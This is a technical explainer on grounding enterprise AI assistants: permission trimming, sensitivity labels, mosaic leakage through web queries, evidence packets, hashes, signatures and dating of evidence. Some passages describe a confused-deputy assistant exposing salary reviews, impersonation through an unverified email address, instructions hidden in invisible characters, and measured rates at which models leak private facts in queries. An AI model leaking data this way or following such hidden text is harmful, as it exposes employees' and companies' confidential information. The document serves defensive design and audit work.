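The indexer needs an account that can read many files. Microsoft's requires full control of every SharePoint site or, more cautiously, of selected sites. If the assistant also uses this account to answer questions, trimming still runs, but it checks the account's permissions instead of the employee's. Because the account can read everything, anyone can get the salary reviews by asking for them. Security engineers call such an assistant a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority to do what the person asking is not allowed to do.

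The application therefore has to send two credentials with each query, one for itself and one for the employee. In Azure AI Search, Microsoft's search platform for developers, the employee's credential is an access token in a separate header. For a live source, the platform exchanges this token for one that the source accepts.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens if a developer forgets to include the employee's token in a query. In *Query a knowledge base using the retrieve action or MCP endpoint*, Microsoft warns that results from permission-enabled sources then come back unfiltered. But on its query-time enforcement page, Microsoft says that since November 2025 such a query returns only documents that are open to everyone. Both pages cover the same version of the software. If the developer didn't switch on permission copying when creating an indexed source, the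 index has no permission lists to check, and every user can retrieve every document in it, even with a token. The obvious test is to search for a file that only the finance director may read, once without a token and once with a junior employee's.

In Amazon's system, the application passes the employee's email address, and AWS warns that the service doesn't verify it. The application must take the address from the employee's sign-in. If the language model fills in the address from the conversation instead, a user might get the finance director's files just by claiming to be the director. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with assistants that query company databases, argues for enforcing permissions outside the language model and before the query runs.

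The same paper discusses cases where a person is allowed to see only part of the answer. For example, the employee might ask whether sales or engineering spends more on travel when she has access to only one of the two figures. An honest assistant would give her that figure and say that it couldn't make the comparison. But for some subjects, such as a planned merger, even "you don't have access to that" reveals too much. Amazon's service omits whatever it can't confirm without saying so, which protects the secret but leaves the user unable to tell a forbidden document from one that doesn't exist.

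An answer may also have several readers. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval must respect the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction. In a group chat, a passage would have to pass the test above for every member. This is the right rule for secrecy, but it can be annoying. If someone adds a contractor who can't read the travel policy, the assistant can no longer answer the mileage question there. Stored results also need a permission check, which a gateway skips if it reuses one person's private results for a colleague's similar question.

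### Sensitivity labels

Many companies also mark documents as "Internal" or "Confidential". These sensitivity labels show how secret a document is, not how reliable it is. They are separate from trust labels, which limit what the model may use a passage for.

In Microsoft's system, companies define the labels in a product called Purview, and the indexer copies each document's label into the index. When a query arrives, the service checks the label's policy, including whether the employee has the EXTRACT right, which is roughly the right to copy text out of the document. An employee without that right may be able to open a contract on screen, but the assistant isn't allowed to quote it to her.

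Labels have the same weaknesses as copied permissions. Microsoft notes that if a manager changes a file from "Internal" to "Confidential", the index keeps the old label until the next successful run. Every passage also needs the label, or the service won't filter them correctly.

The service then returns each document's label and an overall label for the response, usually the most restrictive of them. An application can use the overall label to show a warning or disable copying, but the service doesn't do this for it. The overall label can be too strict. If the search for the travel policy, which is "Internal", also returns a "Confidential" memo about executive travel, the response is labelled "Confidential", even though the 0.62 figure doesn't come from the memo. If this happens often, people will start to ignore the warning.

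### Foundry IQ

Microsoft's Foundry IQ combines private and public search. A developer creates a knowledge base, attaches knowledge sources to it, and gives any number of assistants access to it. Indexed sources hold copies of documents, while remote sources answer live. Microsoft's worked example joins three remote ones:

| Source | What it searches | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Work IQ | Mail, chats, files and meetings | The employee's token |
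| Fabric IQ | Business data, organised as entities and relationships | The employee's token |
| Web IQ | Web pages, news and videos | The company's stored key |

For the mileage question, Web IQ could supply the official rate and Work IQ the travel policy. Work IQ might also find a calendar entry confirming that the trip was on 3 March. By default, Foundry IQ gives the question and the conversation so far to a language model, which writes subqueries. Foundry IQ runs these in parallel, uses a ranking model to order the results, and merges them. It can return the passages or have a model write an answer with citations.

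When a question needs several sources and one fails, Foundry IQ by default returns what it got from the others and marks the response as partial. If Work IQ times out, for example, the model receives the tax authority's page without the policy and may wrongly answer 0.64. A developer can instead mark a source as required, so that the whole request fails if that source does. That setting is better here because a plausible wrong answer is worse than a failed request.

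The three-source combination was still in preview in Microsoft's example, and each person who uses Work IQ needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. In the April 2026 version of its search interface, Microsoft made web sources generally available but kept document-level permissions for two kinds of stored files in preview. Microsoft doesn't recommend preview features for production, so a company that avoids them could send queries to the web before it could filter those files by user permissions.

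### What an outgoing query can reveal

A web search sends information outside the company. Suppose the employee's calendar shows that she drove to Norvik Tools, a small manufacturer, and another file shows that her company hopes to buy it. A model that has read both might search for "driving distance to Norvik Tools" and later for "employee transfer rules after an acquisition". Neither query contains a secret, but anyone who sees both can guess the plan. Researchers call this the mosaic effect. Unlike the theft of data through hidden instructions, it needs no attacker inside the company. Permission trimming doesn't prevent it, since the employee may be entitled to read both files.

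*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures the leakage of private facts through web queries, using 1,001 chains of linked questions. Most chains alternate between private documents from three fictional companies and a fixed collection of web pages, and each question uses the answer to the previous one. In one example, a retailer's files give its traffic growth for 2020 as 15%, and the next question asks in which year Instagram's content share was 15%. A second model acts as the adversary, seeing only the web queries, in order. It tries to answer questions about the company's private facts or to state such facts unprompted. A chain counts as leaking if the adversary gets at least one fact fully or partly right.

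Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, leaked in 34.0% of chains. Prompting it to avoid leaks lowered this only to 25.5%, and most of the drop came from making fewer web searches. The same prompt helped Gemma4-31B-IT a lot but barely helped StepFun-3.5-Flash.

Gurung and colleagues then trained the small model to write better queries and choose better documents. Training it only for the task made the leakage worse, partly because the model searched more often. They therefore added a penalty, based on a classifier that estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks. For a new batch of queries w, with W the recent batches including w, the penalty is the larger of

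direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

If the leak probability is 0.2 for the new batch alone, 0.4 for the earlier batches, and 0.8 for all of them together, the direct term is 0 and the mosaic term is 0.3. The model therefore loses reward for a query that looks harmless alone but makes a leak likely when combined with earlier ones.

| Version of the model | Chains fully solved | Chains that leaked |
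|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained with the penalty | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| With the penalty and a privacy prompt | 57.4% | 5.1% |
| With the penalty, and all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

The rates aren't reliable estimates for a real company, because the researchers designed the questions to provoke leaks, the adversary saw every query, and the trained models were small. A single model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, also wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced it as adversary and judge on 100 chains, measured leakage was higher throughout, at 52.0% for the original model and 14.3% for the one trained with the penalty. But the ranking stayed the same, so the training does seem to reduce leakage.

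### Rewriting queries and separating searches

Query rewriting removes private details from a query before it is sent. The trained model learned to do this itself, naming the company in 16.8% of its web queries, compared with 42.9% for the original model. It found the right web answers about as often as the model trained only for the task. An automatic filter is cruder, and removing every name lowered the share of chains solved by 5.5 percentage points. A filter that also removed dates would spoil the mileage query, which needs its date.

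Rewriting queries also hides less from the search provider than these figures suggest. Foundry IQ calls Web IQ with the company's own key, so the provider can tell which company sent a query even if the query doesn't name it. One key may also cover the whole company, which would let the provider combine queries from many employees.

Separate retrieval paths are a stronger remedy. The component that writes the web query receives only the employee's question, or a cleaned version of it, and never the private documents. Another component searches the private files, and the model combines the results only when it writes the answer. This works for the mileage question because looking up the official rate doesn't require the travel policy. It fails when the public search depends on a private fact. If the employee asks for recent news about the client she visited on 3 March, the service must send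 the client's name to the web or leave the question unanswered.

Foundry IQ doesn't impose this separation. Microsoft says the subqueries can draw on the conversation history, which may include private facts from an earlier answer. A developer can keep the web source in a separate knowledge base and pass it only the public part of each question. The activity log records the subqueries, so the company can check what it has sent. On balance, separate paths are the better default, with rewriting reserved for questions that need a private fact in the query.

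### Where the data goes

In March 2026, Microsoft's documentation for its Bing-based web source stated that customer data sent to it "flows outside the Azure compliance and Geo boundary". A query may leave the region where the customer has agreed to keep its data, and it isn't covered by Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, the standard contract terms on handling customer data. American government customers who use the source also give up Microsoft's special commitments on data location and staff screening. Customers therefore lose contractual protections that they may have promised their own clients.

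The warning still seems to apply, in a more general form. In June 2026, Microsoft cautioned that connecting its preview search features to other services, whether its own or another company's, "might result in data processing or storage outside of the Azure compliance boundary", and made the customer responsible for managing this. The stricter March wording is about the Bing-based source, so a company that connects Web IQ instead would need to check the Web IQ terms.

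An organisation that can't accept these terms can switch off the web source and keep its own copy of the few public pages it needs. The mileage assistant would then find the tax authority's page in the company's index without sending any query to the web. Someone would have to replace the copy whenever the mileage rate changed.

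## What an evidence packet records

Suppose the employee drove 300 kilometres on 3 March and the company paid her 186. The following January, an auditor asks why. By then the tax authority's page shows a new rate of 0.66, the travel policy is on version 5, and the links under the assistant's answer lead to text that the assistant never read. To justify the payment, the company needs the text that the service found on 10 March and a record of where it came from, both of which an evidence packet holds.

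### Provenance, citation, authenticity and truth

Provenance is the record of where a passage came from and how it was processed. For the official rate, it might show that the service fetched the tax authority's page at 9:14 on 10 March, converted it to plain text and extracted one row of a table.

A citation usually shows the reader only a title and an address, which are a small part of the provenance. Suppose an assistant reports a figure of 0.64 from a page it retrieved in March, and the page is later changed to say 0.66. An auditor who follows the citation in January will find 0.66 and may think the assistant made a mistake. If the provenance record includes the retrieved text, the auditor can see that the page gave 0.64 in March.

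A passage is authentic if it comes from the source named in its record. Suppose someone copies the tax authority's page to another domain and changes the rate to 0.70. A service that takes the publisher's name from the page heading will record "Tax authority" as the source. The address in the record exposes the fake only if someone compares it with the tax authority's real address.

An authentic passage with a complete record can still be false. The blog post with the old rate has a real author and address, but it is wrong about 3 March. A colleague who remembers the 0.64 has a true figure with no provenance. Provenance helps the company trace a wrong figure to its source and find the other answers that relied on it.

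### The fields of a packet

The mileage answer needs two packets, which might look like this:

| Field | Tax authority's page | Travel policy | What someone can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source identity | Tax authority | Finance department | Who is responsible for the text |
| Address | Web address of the rates page | Document ID, version 4 | Where to find the original |
| Location | "Private cars" table, characters 1,204 to 1,236 | Page 7, section 5 | Which words the service took |
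| Text | "0.64 per kilometre from 1 January" | "The official rate, up to 0.62 per kilometre" | What the model received |
| Hash | Of the passage and the saved page | Of the passage and the file | Whether the stored text has changed |
| Dates | In force from 1 January, retrieved 10 March | In force from 1 February, indexed 2 February | Whether the text applied to the trip |
| Query | "official rate per kilometre, private car, in force on 3 March" | "travel policy, private car, in force on 3 March" | Why the search found it |
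| Transformations | HTML to text, comments removed, table split into rows | PDF to text, split by section | Whether processing changed the meaning |
| Permission | Public | All employees, including her | Whether she had the right to read it |
| Trust label | Evidence on tax rates | Evidence on company rules | What the model could use it for |

An evidence packet records a source's identity and address in separate fields because publishers move to new sites and domains change owners. The address of a private document also needs a version number. Without one, an auditor who later opens a company's travel policy, for example, may read a different version from the one the model used.

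Character positions identify a passage exactly, but only in one version of the extracted text. They are measured from the start of that text, so if a new version of the converter keeps one more line of the page's menu, every later position shifts. It is safer to store a few words from before and after the passage as well. These also show which figure is meant if 0.64 appears twice on the page, once for cars and once for vans.

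The text field has to contain exactly what the model received. Suppose the service trimmed the passage to "0.64 per kilometre" to save space but stored the whole sentence in the packet, including the date that limits when the rate applies. If the model then wrongly applied the rate to a trip in December, an investigator would conclude that the model had ignored the date, when in fact it hadn't received it.

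The operator can use the list of transformations to trace errors that are invisible in the passage itself. If the converter misaligns two columns of a table, the motorcycle rate may end up beside the word "car", and the passage will still look correct. The list should include the converter's version number so that, when someone discovers the fault, the operator can find every passage that version produced.

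Readers can also use the query to explain a bad result. If the service searched with a hypothetical answer that contained "0.60", they can see from the packet why the blog post ranked so high.

The packet records several dates because a page's publication date, the date its content takes effect and the date of retrieval can all differ. The service sets the trust label according to the operator's rules. The permission field records the result of the access check on 10 March, because an access list from the following January wouldn't show whether the employee had the right to read the policy on that date.

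A packet for a private document copies part of that document, so a log of stored packets could expose private information, such as salary reviews, to anyone who can read the log. The log needs access controls at least as strict as those on the original files. When a company has to delete a file, it may also have to delete the packets made from it.

Packets can't record what the search missed. If the assistant had found only the tax authority's page and answered 0.64, that page's packet would be flawless. The service therefore also needs to log the whole request, including the sources it searched, any errors, the passages it dropped and the packets that reached the model. This log would also help show whether an answer of 0.60 came from the blog post or from the model's training.

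### Tracing a passage with PROV

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many web standards, published PROV, a general model of provenance with three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed content, such as one version of a page. An activity uses entities or produces new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for what happened.

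Suppose the service extracts the rate from the tax authority's page and a model then summarises it. In PROV, the page as it stood on 10 March is an entity, attributed to the tax authority. Extraction is an activity that used the page and generated the passage. The converter is the agent associated with it, acting on behalf of the company. Summarising is a second activity, which used the passage and generated the sentence "The official rate is 0.64". Its agent is the model. In PROV's notation, the extraction step is:

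used(extraction, page)

wasGeneratedBy(passage, extraction)

wasDerivedFrom(passage, page)

The page with the new rate in January is a different entity, even though it has the same address.

Suppose a colleague asks which official rate applied in December, and the assistant answers 0.64 from the stored summary. An investigator can trace that answer through the summary to its source passage. The passage includes "from 1 January" but the summary has no date, so the error happened in the summarising step, not in the converter.

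PROV also separates use from derivation. A log can show that the passage was in the model's context window when the model wrote the summary, so the activity used the passage. But the model might have taken the figure from its training instead. Under PROV, you can't infer that a summary derives from a passage just because the same activity used the passage and generated the summary. A careful service would record use automatically, but record derivation only after comparing the two texts.

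PROV is a vocabulary with no built-in way to detect false statements, so a dishonest operator could write a valid PROV record for a page that never existed.

### What a hash proves

A hash is a short number computed from a text. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the auditor recomputes the stored passage's hash and it matches the recorded one, the passage hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash.

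That guarantee is only as good as the protection of the hash. An employee who can edit the log could change "0.60" to "0.64", compute a new hash and replace the old one. A hash chain makes this harder. Each packet's entry h depends on the one before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ + packetₙ)

Here the plus sign means joining the texts end to end. Altering packet 5 changes h₅ and every later entry. If the company sends the latest entry to an outside party each evening, nobody can change an earlier day's records undetected.

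The operator also has to decide what to hash. Many web pages contain adverts or session codes that change on every visit, so two copies fetched a second apart may have different hashes even though the mileage rate is the same. The extracted passage is more stable, but its hash doesn't help find conversion errors. It makes sense to save the original page and hash both the page and the passage.

Storing a hash without the text saves space, but it doesn't protect private information that is short and predictable, because someone can guess the text and check the guess against the hash. Anyone who knows that a passage reads "The cap is 0.__" can hash all hundred possibilities and see which one matches. A salary can be found almost as easily. A keyed hash also depends on a secret number, the key, and prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

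### What a signature proves

A digital signature adds an identity to a hash. The signer signs the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text. To conclude that the tax authority signed it, the auditor also needs a certificate or register that links the key to the authority, and has to assume that nobody stole the key.

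A signature can still be valid after the facts it covers are out of date. If the tax authority had signed last year's page, the signature on the 0.60 rate would still be valid on 10 March. A signature on a whole page also can't verify a single row cut from it, so the service has to keep the whole page, check its signature, and then show that the passage occurs in it.

Most web pages reach a service over an encrypted HTTPS connection, which assures the service that it is connected to the right domain. But the connection leaves no proof that a third party can check later, so the auditor has to trust the company's log. The auditor would not have to do so if the tax authority's web server signed its responses. Servers can do this with HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2024.

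### Content credentials for text

The best-known scheme for signing published material comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its content credentials are signed records, called manifests, that describe a file's origin and editing history and include a hash to tie the record to the file. People mostly associate them with photographs and video. The technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes the scheme as a way to store verifiable information "whose trustworthiness can be assessed based on a defined trust model". So a manifest contains claims by an identifiable signer, and the reader still has to decide whether to believe them.

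The scheme now covers text too. According to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a web page's manifest can go in the head of the HTML file or be linked from there. In plain text, the manifest goes at the end as a string of invisible characters. There are 256 of these characters, so each can represent one byte.

The method uses invisible characters because they survive copying and pasting. But according to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library that implements the method, the specification recommends it only where no other method is feasible. It also works poorly with retrieval. Splitting a document leaves the invisible characters in the last passage only, and converting a web page to text usually discards the head. Some services also strip invisible characters because attackers hide instructions in them, and doing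 so would delete the manifest. A grounding service should therefore check credentials before it extracts anything, and record the result in the packet.

C2PA also allows manifests to be stored in a separate repository, which suits text better. Its guidance says time-stamped manifests provide "proof of existence" for a file at a trusted time. In principle, the company could use one to show that its saved copy of the rates page existed on 10 March. This would rule out a forgery made in January, but it wouldn't prove that the tax authority wrote the page.

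The specification and working software exist, but a grounding service can't assume that publishers use them. For now, missing credentials aren't a reason to treat a page as suspicious.

### A proposal to sign answers

A newer proposal, *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), applies signatures to the output of models. A model provider seals a response by signing its exact bytes, along with the model's name, the time and a hash of the request. A register lists each provider's keys and authorised servers. Providers can also declare that they seal every response, so that a missing seal is a warning sign. The design follows the systems that authenticate email.

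The request hash could be useful for grounding. If the company's service puts the evidence packets in its request and keeps a copy, the hash in the seal shows that the provider received exactly that evidence. But if the provider runs its own web search after receiving the request, the hash doesn't cover the results. Flores also acknowledges that a provider can sign a false model name. The seal doesn't detect this, but it gives the customer lasting proof that the provider signed that name.

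The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft dated 7 August 2026 and expires on 8 February 2027. It is intended to become an IETF standard, but such drafts are works in progress and anyone can submit one.

### A formal evidence object

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical framework for retrieval published in September, define the evidence for a fact f as a list of six items:

ε_f = (sourceID, locator, spanHash, extract, timestamp, validator)

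If f is "the official car rate is 0.64 from 1 January", the sourceID identifies the tax authority's page and the locator identifies the row. The hash ties the fact to a stable version of the text, and the extract is presumably the text itself. The validator presumably identifies who or what checked the fact. A fixed policy, Admit(f, ε_f), returns 1 if the evidence is good enough for the fact to enter the certified collection and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses the policy, which might require a peer-reviewed publication, a signed database record or a person's approval.

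The paper's most useful idea is the distinction between attestation and extraction. Attestation means that the passage states the fact, which anyone can check by rereading it. Extraction means only that a model has interpreted the passage as stating it. If a model mistakenly takes the rate for cars from the motorcycle row, it has extracted a rate that the page doesn't attest. Wang and Wu let a model propose facts but require an independent check, such as by a second extractor or a human reader, before admitting them. They also want operators to publish the attestation error rate, the share of admitted facts that don't appear in the cited text. A low rate would suggest that the processing is reliable, but not that the sources are. The blog post's figure of 0.60, for example, would pass an attestation check because the post does state it.

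The framework also tracks how a conclusion depends on its evidence. Each source fact gets a variable. Multiplication means that a conclusion needs both facts, and addition means that either route is enough. Let a be the rate on the tax authority's page and p the cap in the travel policy. The answer of 0.62 then has the provenance a·p. If an official gazette g also publishes the rate, the provenance becomes

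a·p + g·p

If the tax authority withdraws its page, the company sets a to 0. The term g·p remains, so the answer still stands. Setting p to 0 leaves nothing, which means that the answer depends entirely on the policy. This gives an operator a quick way to find every answer affected by a withdrawn document. (Wang and Wu's rules combine facts but don't do arithmetic, so comparing the rate with the cap would need an extension.)

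The algebra is reliable only if its variables stand for separate evidence. Two newspapers that copied a figure from the same blog post would wrongly get two variables. Recording where each newspaper got the figure would fix this, but newspapers don't always publish their sources.

Unlike the packet for the mileage question, the evidence object has no separate fields for the query, the transformations or the permissions, and it has only one timestamp. Wang and Wu describe their paper as entirely theoretical and haven't shown that a system built this way works better than any other.

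### What services return

No commercial service returns all the fields in the mileage packet, so an operator has to build part of it.

Web IQ gives the developer structured results, which Microsoft lists as "titles, URLs, snippets, timestamps, and provenance". The developer can pass these to any model and therefore knows what the model read. Microsoft doesn't define "provenance", so it may not include a hash or a history of transformations.

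Azure AI Search returns a response in three parts. The first is a single string of passages for the model, each with a short reference number. The second is a list of references, and the third is an activity log with the subqueries, the sources searched, the time each search took and the models involved. Together these come closest to a full packet, but not all of it is included by default. According to Microsoft, the developer has to request the activity log. In its examples, the source data in each reference is also empty unless the developer turns it on. The reference numbers apply only to one response, so the operator has to save the document key as well to be able to identify the source later.

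Azure can also leave out a document that exceeds the size limit for the response. Microsoft promises a warning if the omitted document is the most relevant one. If the tax authority's page ranks first and the travel policy second, Azure might omit the policy without a warning, and the model would answer 0.64.

Cloudflare's AI Search returns its answer with the passages it gave to the model, which it calls chunks. According to Cloudflare's guide *Show source citations in responses*, each chunk has its text, a relevance score, a file name or web address, a timestamp and any metadata the customer added. The guide's sample code keeps only the first 200 characters of each chunk for display. That is enough for a citation, but a developer who saves the same snippets for audit may lose the sentence the answer relied on. Another example groups all chunks from one document under a single citation,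 so the reader can't tell which chunk supports which claim.

Anthropic's citation format, introduced in 2025, can attach citations to each block of text in an answer. A citation to a document gives the quoted words, the document's title and the quotation's position, which is a range of characters in plain text or a range of pages in a PDF. A citation to a web search result gives the page's address and a quotation of up to 150 characters. The search also returns the page's content in encrypted form, which the developer can send back to the model in a later turn but can't read.

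Google attaches grounding metadata to a finished answer. Google Cloud's *Grounding API* describes one field for the level of support and another for the sources. For Google Maps, a source has a title, a web address and an identifier for the place or review. Google's integration with the search company Parallel lists its web sources in the same way. By default, Google Cloud's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* allows the model up to 100,000 characters of excerpts from ten results. An operator who saves only the web addresses of those results does not keep the excerpts the model may have read.

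Microsoft's older Grounding with Bing Search is designed not to give developers the retrieved passages. The *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* define the service as including access to output "after being processed and summarized using an LLM", so developers receive one model's summary of the evidence.

| Service | What the developer receives | Main gap for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Web IQ | Passages with addresses and timestamps | Licence limits on keeping them |
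| Azure AI Search | Passages, references and an activity log | Log and source data need switching on |
| Cloudflare AI Search | Answer and the chunks behind it | No listed position within the document |
| Anthropic, supplied documents | Answer with exact quotations and positions | Little about how the documents were found |
| Anthropic, web search | Answer with short quotations | Page content is encrypted |
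| Google with Parallel | Answer with a list of sources | Addresses don't preserve the text |
| Grounding with Bing Search | Summary with citations | No raw passages |

Suppose the company had used a service of the last kind and stored "The official rate is 0.64" with a link. In January the link leads to a page that gives 0.66. The auditor can't tell whether the page gave 0.64 in March, whether the summary left out a condition such as "for the first 10,000 kilometres", or whether the figure came from the model's training. The auditor also can't check the retrieved text for a hidden instruction. An archived copy might show what the page contained in March, but it wouldn't show which part the model read.

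Azure can create the same gap if a developer lets it summarise web results. Microsoft says the activity log includes the number of tokens the summary used and the name of the model, but these don't show what the text said.

### When the licence forbids keeping the evidence

An auditor wants the company to keep the passages, but the search provider's licence may require the company to delete them. Microsoft's terms of use for Web IQ, for example, forbid most storage of results. The company may hold passages only as long as it takes to complete a single request, and must then delete them immediately. An answer written from them may stay in the user's chat history for up to 30 days, or longer if the company refreshes it. The company may also keep an answer and its links as part of an internal document, such as a memo, as far as copyright law allows.

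The chat containing the mileage answer would therefore normally be gone by 9 April, nine months before the audit. If the employee had pasted the answer into her expense claim, the company could probably keep it, but without the full passages. Quotations from any one source can't exceed 200 characters, or the website's own limit if that is lower. That is enough for a mileage rate but not for a page of conditions.

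Microsoft's terms also forbid customers from using the content to evaluate a language model or to evaluate and improve services. A monthly test that compares old answers with their passages would seem to break both this rule and the storage rule. Unless Microsoft waives the requirement, customers must report to it within 15 minutes which results their application used and which the user acted on. Microsoft may therefore have a better record of the evidence than its customer does. The terms also exclude Web IQ from Microsoft's Data Protection Addendum, so it offers no more protection in that respect than the older Bing-based source.

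Parallel's search on Google Cloud has much looser terms, at least as Google presents them. Shi (2026), a product manager at Google, writes in *Expanding Choice in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* that customers can cache web data, store it permanently and process the results with other models. Shi suggests uses such as filling gaps in a product catalogue, but the same terms would let a company keep its evidence packets until an audit.

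Shi's article is a product announcement, and the contract may be narrower than the article suggests. Google sells the integration as a "Separate Offering", and according to Parallel's documentation, Parallel's terms govern the search itself. A page's publisher may also not allow others to keep copies of it, even if the search company does.

Parallel's "zero data retention" option limits what the provider keeps about the customer's searches, not what the customer may keep. This protects privacy but leaves the customer's own log as the only record. Google's other web services wouldn't help an auditor much either. According to Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise*, ordinary grounding with Google Search keeps reliability logs for up to three days, and the enterprise version stores no customer data. For Google Maps, the July 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative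 AI Preview Products* let customers store the text for 30 days, but only to improve its display or maintain a model's context window, not to keep evidence for an audit.

A company that uses Web IQ might keep a hash of each passage instead of the text. Microsoft's terms don't mention hashes, so the company would need legal advice first. An auditor who obtains the text elsewhere could check it against the hash to confirm that it is what the model read. But if the page has changed and nobody else kept a copy, the auditor can't recover the text from the hash.

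Using Web IQ to find a page and then downloading a copy from the publisher is also risky, because the terms give "using links for crawling or scraping" as an example of misusing stored answers. It is safer to fetch important pages from addresses the company already knows. For example, the company needs the tax authority's rates page for every mileage claim, and can save a copy whenever the page changes, if the authority permits this. The travel policy is simpler, because the company owns it and can keep version 4 for as long as its own rules require.

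## Dating evidence and judging whether it still holds

A saved copy of the tax authority's page can prove that the page gave a rate of 0.64 on 10 March, but not that 0.64 was the rate for a trip on 3 March. To establish that, the service has to check when the rate took effect and whether another has replaced it. Most pages carry a date, but it usually isn't the date the rate took effect. It may be the date of the last edit, for example.

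### Kinds of date

A passage can have at least five dates:

| Date | Where the service gets it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When the fact began and ceased to hold | The text, or a field such as "in force from" | Often missing, or lost when the service splits the page |
| When the publisher released the text | The byline or the page's metadata | The publisher can enter any date |
| When the text last changed | An "updated on" line or the web server's records | Some edits don't change it, and trivial ones may reset it |
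| When a crawler copied the page | The search provider | The page may have changed since |
| When the service retrieved the passage | The service's own clock | The passage may come from an old copy |

Only the first row settles whether a passage applies to 3 March. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that remains true until 2022, while one from 2023 may describe events of 2020, so it attaches periods of validity to facts instead of documents. The tax authority's page needs this because it contains two rates, 0.64 and 0.60, which apply to different periods.

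The retrieval date is the easiest date to get right and the least informative. If the service retrieves the page on 10 March from an index that last copied it on 28 December, it gets last year's rate labelled 10 March. The packet should record both the crawl date and the retrieval date.

### How page dates mislead

Some of the best evidence on page dates comes from research on forecasting. To test a forecasting program on past events, researchers have to hide every page that reveals the outcome, and many use search engines' date filters to do it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 questions with known outcomes. They searched for pages from before each question opened, but about a third of the pages they got contained later information. At least one page contained a strong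 clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one gave the answer away for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. These figures are approximate because a language model graded the pages, and it matched human graders 76% of the time.

Several kinds of page with later information got through. The owners of a missile database first published in 2017 kept adding launches until 2023. An article from 2016 had a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Older pages had had more time to change, and on Google the share with later information was 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025.

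Similarly, if the auditor of the mileage payment searches in January for pages from before 4 March, the filter may return the tax authority's page with its original date but the new rate of 0.66.

One remedy is to ignore the stated date and check the text. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) removes the date from each search result and has a language model discard any result that describes later events. *OracleProto* (2026) used a similar system and found later facts in 137 of 10,000 results that had passed its filter. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no others in a sample of 1,000. That rate of about 1.4% is much lower than a third, although the two studies used different questions and definitions. But OracleProto's filter also discards announcements of scheduled events. A mileage service needs those announcements, because a tax authority may announce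 January's rate in December.

Dates can also make old text look new. If the blogger corrects a typo in last year's post on 5 March, the blogging software may change the date at the top even though the rate in the post is still 0.60.

### A decay score prefers the blog post

Many services try to favour current information with a decay score, which falls by half each time a passage's age increases by a fixed half-life:

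score = 2^(−age / half-life)

With a half-life of 30 days, the two public pages get these scores on 10 March:

| Passage | Date on the page | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, 0.60 | 5 March | 5 days | 0.89 |
| Tax authority's page, 0.64 | 1 January | 68 days | 0.21 |

The wrong page scores more than four times as high as the right one. Services usually combine this score with similarity to the question, but that may not help. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) gives similarity a default weight of 0.7 and decay 0.3. With those weights, the tax authority's page ranks first only if its cosine similarity is at least 0.29 higher than the blog's, which is unlikely when the two passages use almost the same words. A half-life of a year would reduce the required difference to 0.05, but no half-life can give the older page the higher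 decay score.

The formula is justified for facts that change at random. If such a fact changes once every m days on average, the probability that it is still true after a days is e^(−a/m), which is the same curve with a half-life of 0.69m. A half-life of 30 days therefore assumes that the fact changes about every 43 days. That might suit the price of a flight, but the mileage rate changes on 1 January and then stays the same for a year, so a page from 2 January is good for almost twelve months and one from 30 December is out of date in two days.

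### Testing whether a rate was in force

A validity test uses the period for which a fact holds. A passage passes for a date t if

start ≤ t < end

where the end is the first day on which the fact no longer holds. For 3 March, the test gives:

| Passage | Start | End | In force on 3 March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rate, 0.64 | 1 January | None known | Yes |
| Official rate, 0.60 | Earlier | 1 January | No |
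| Blog post, 0.60 | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Travel policy version 4, cap 0.62 | 1 February | None known | Yes |
| Travel policy version 3, cap 0.58 | Earlier | 1 February | No |

The test selects the official rate of 0.64 and the cap of 0.62, so the answer is 0.62. For the late claim for 20 January, it selects 0.64 and the cap of 0.58, so the answer is 0.58. The service shouldn't fill in the blog's missing date as 5 March, because the blog would then pass the test for a trip on 6 March, though not for one on 3 March.

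The test uses the date of the trip because this company pays the rate in force on that day. Another company might use the date of the claim, and the service would then have to test 10 March. The service can't tell from the employee's question which date applies, so it has to find the rule in the policy.

"None known" is also an assumption. If the finance department issued version 5 on 1 March and the indexer hasn't copied it yet, version 4 will still pass. The service can reduce this risk by checking the document store for a newer version before it answers.

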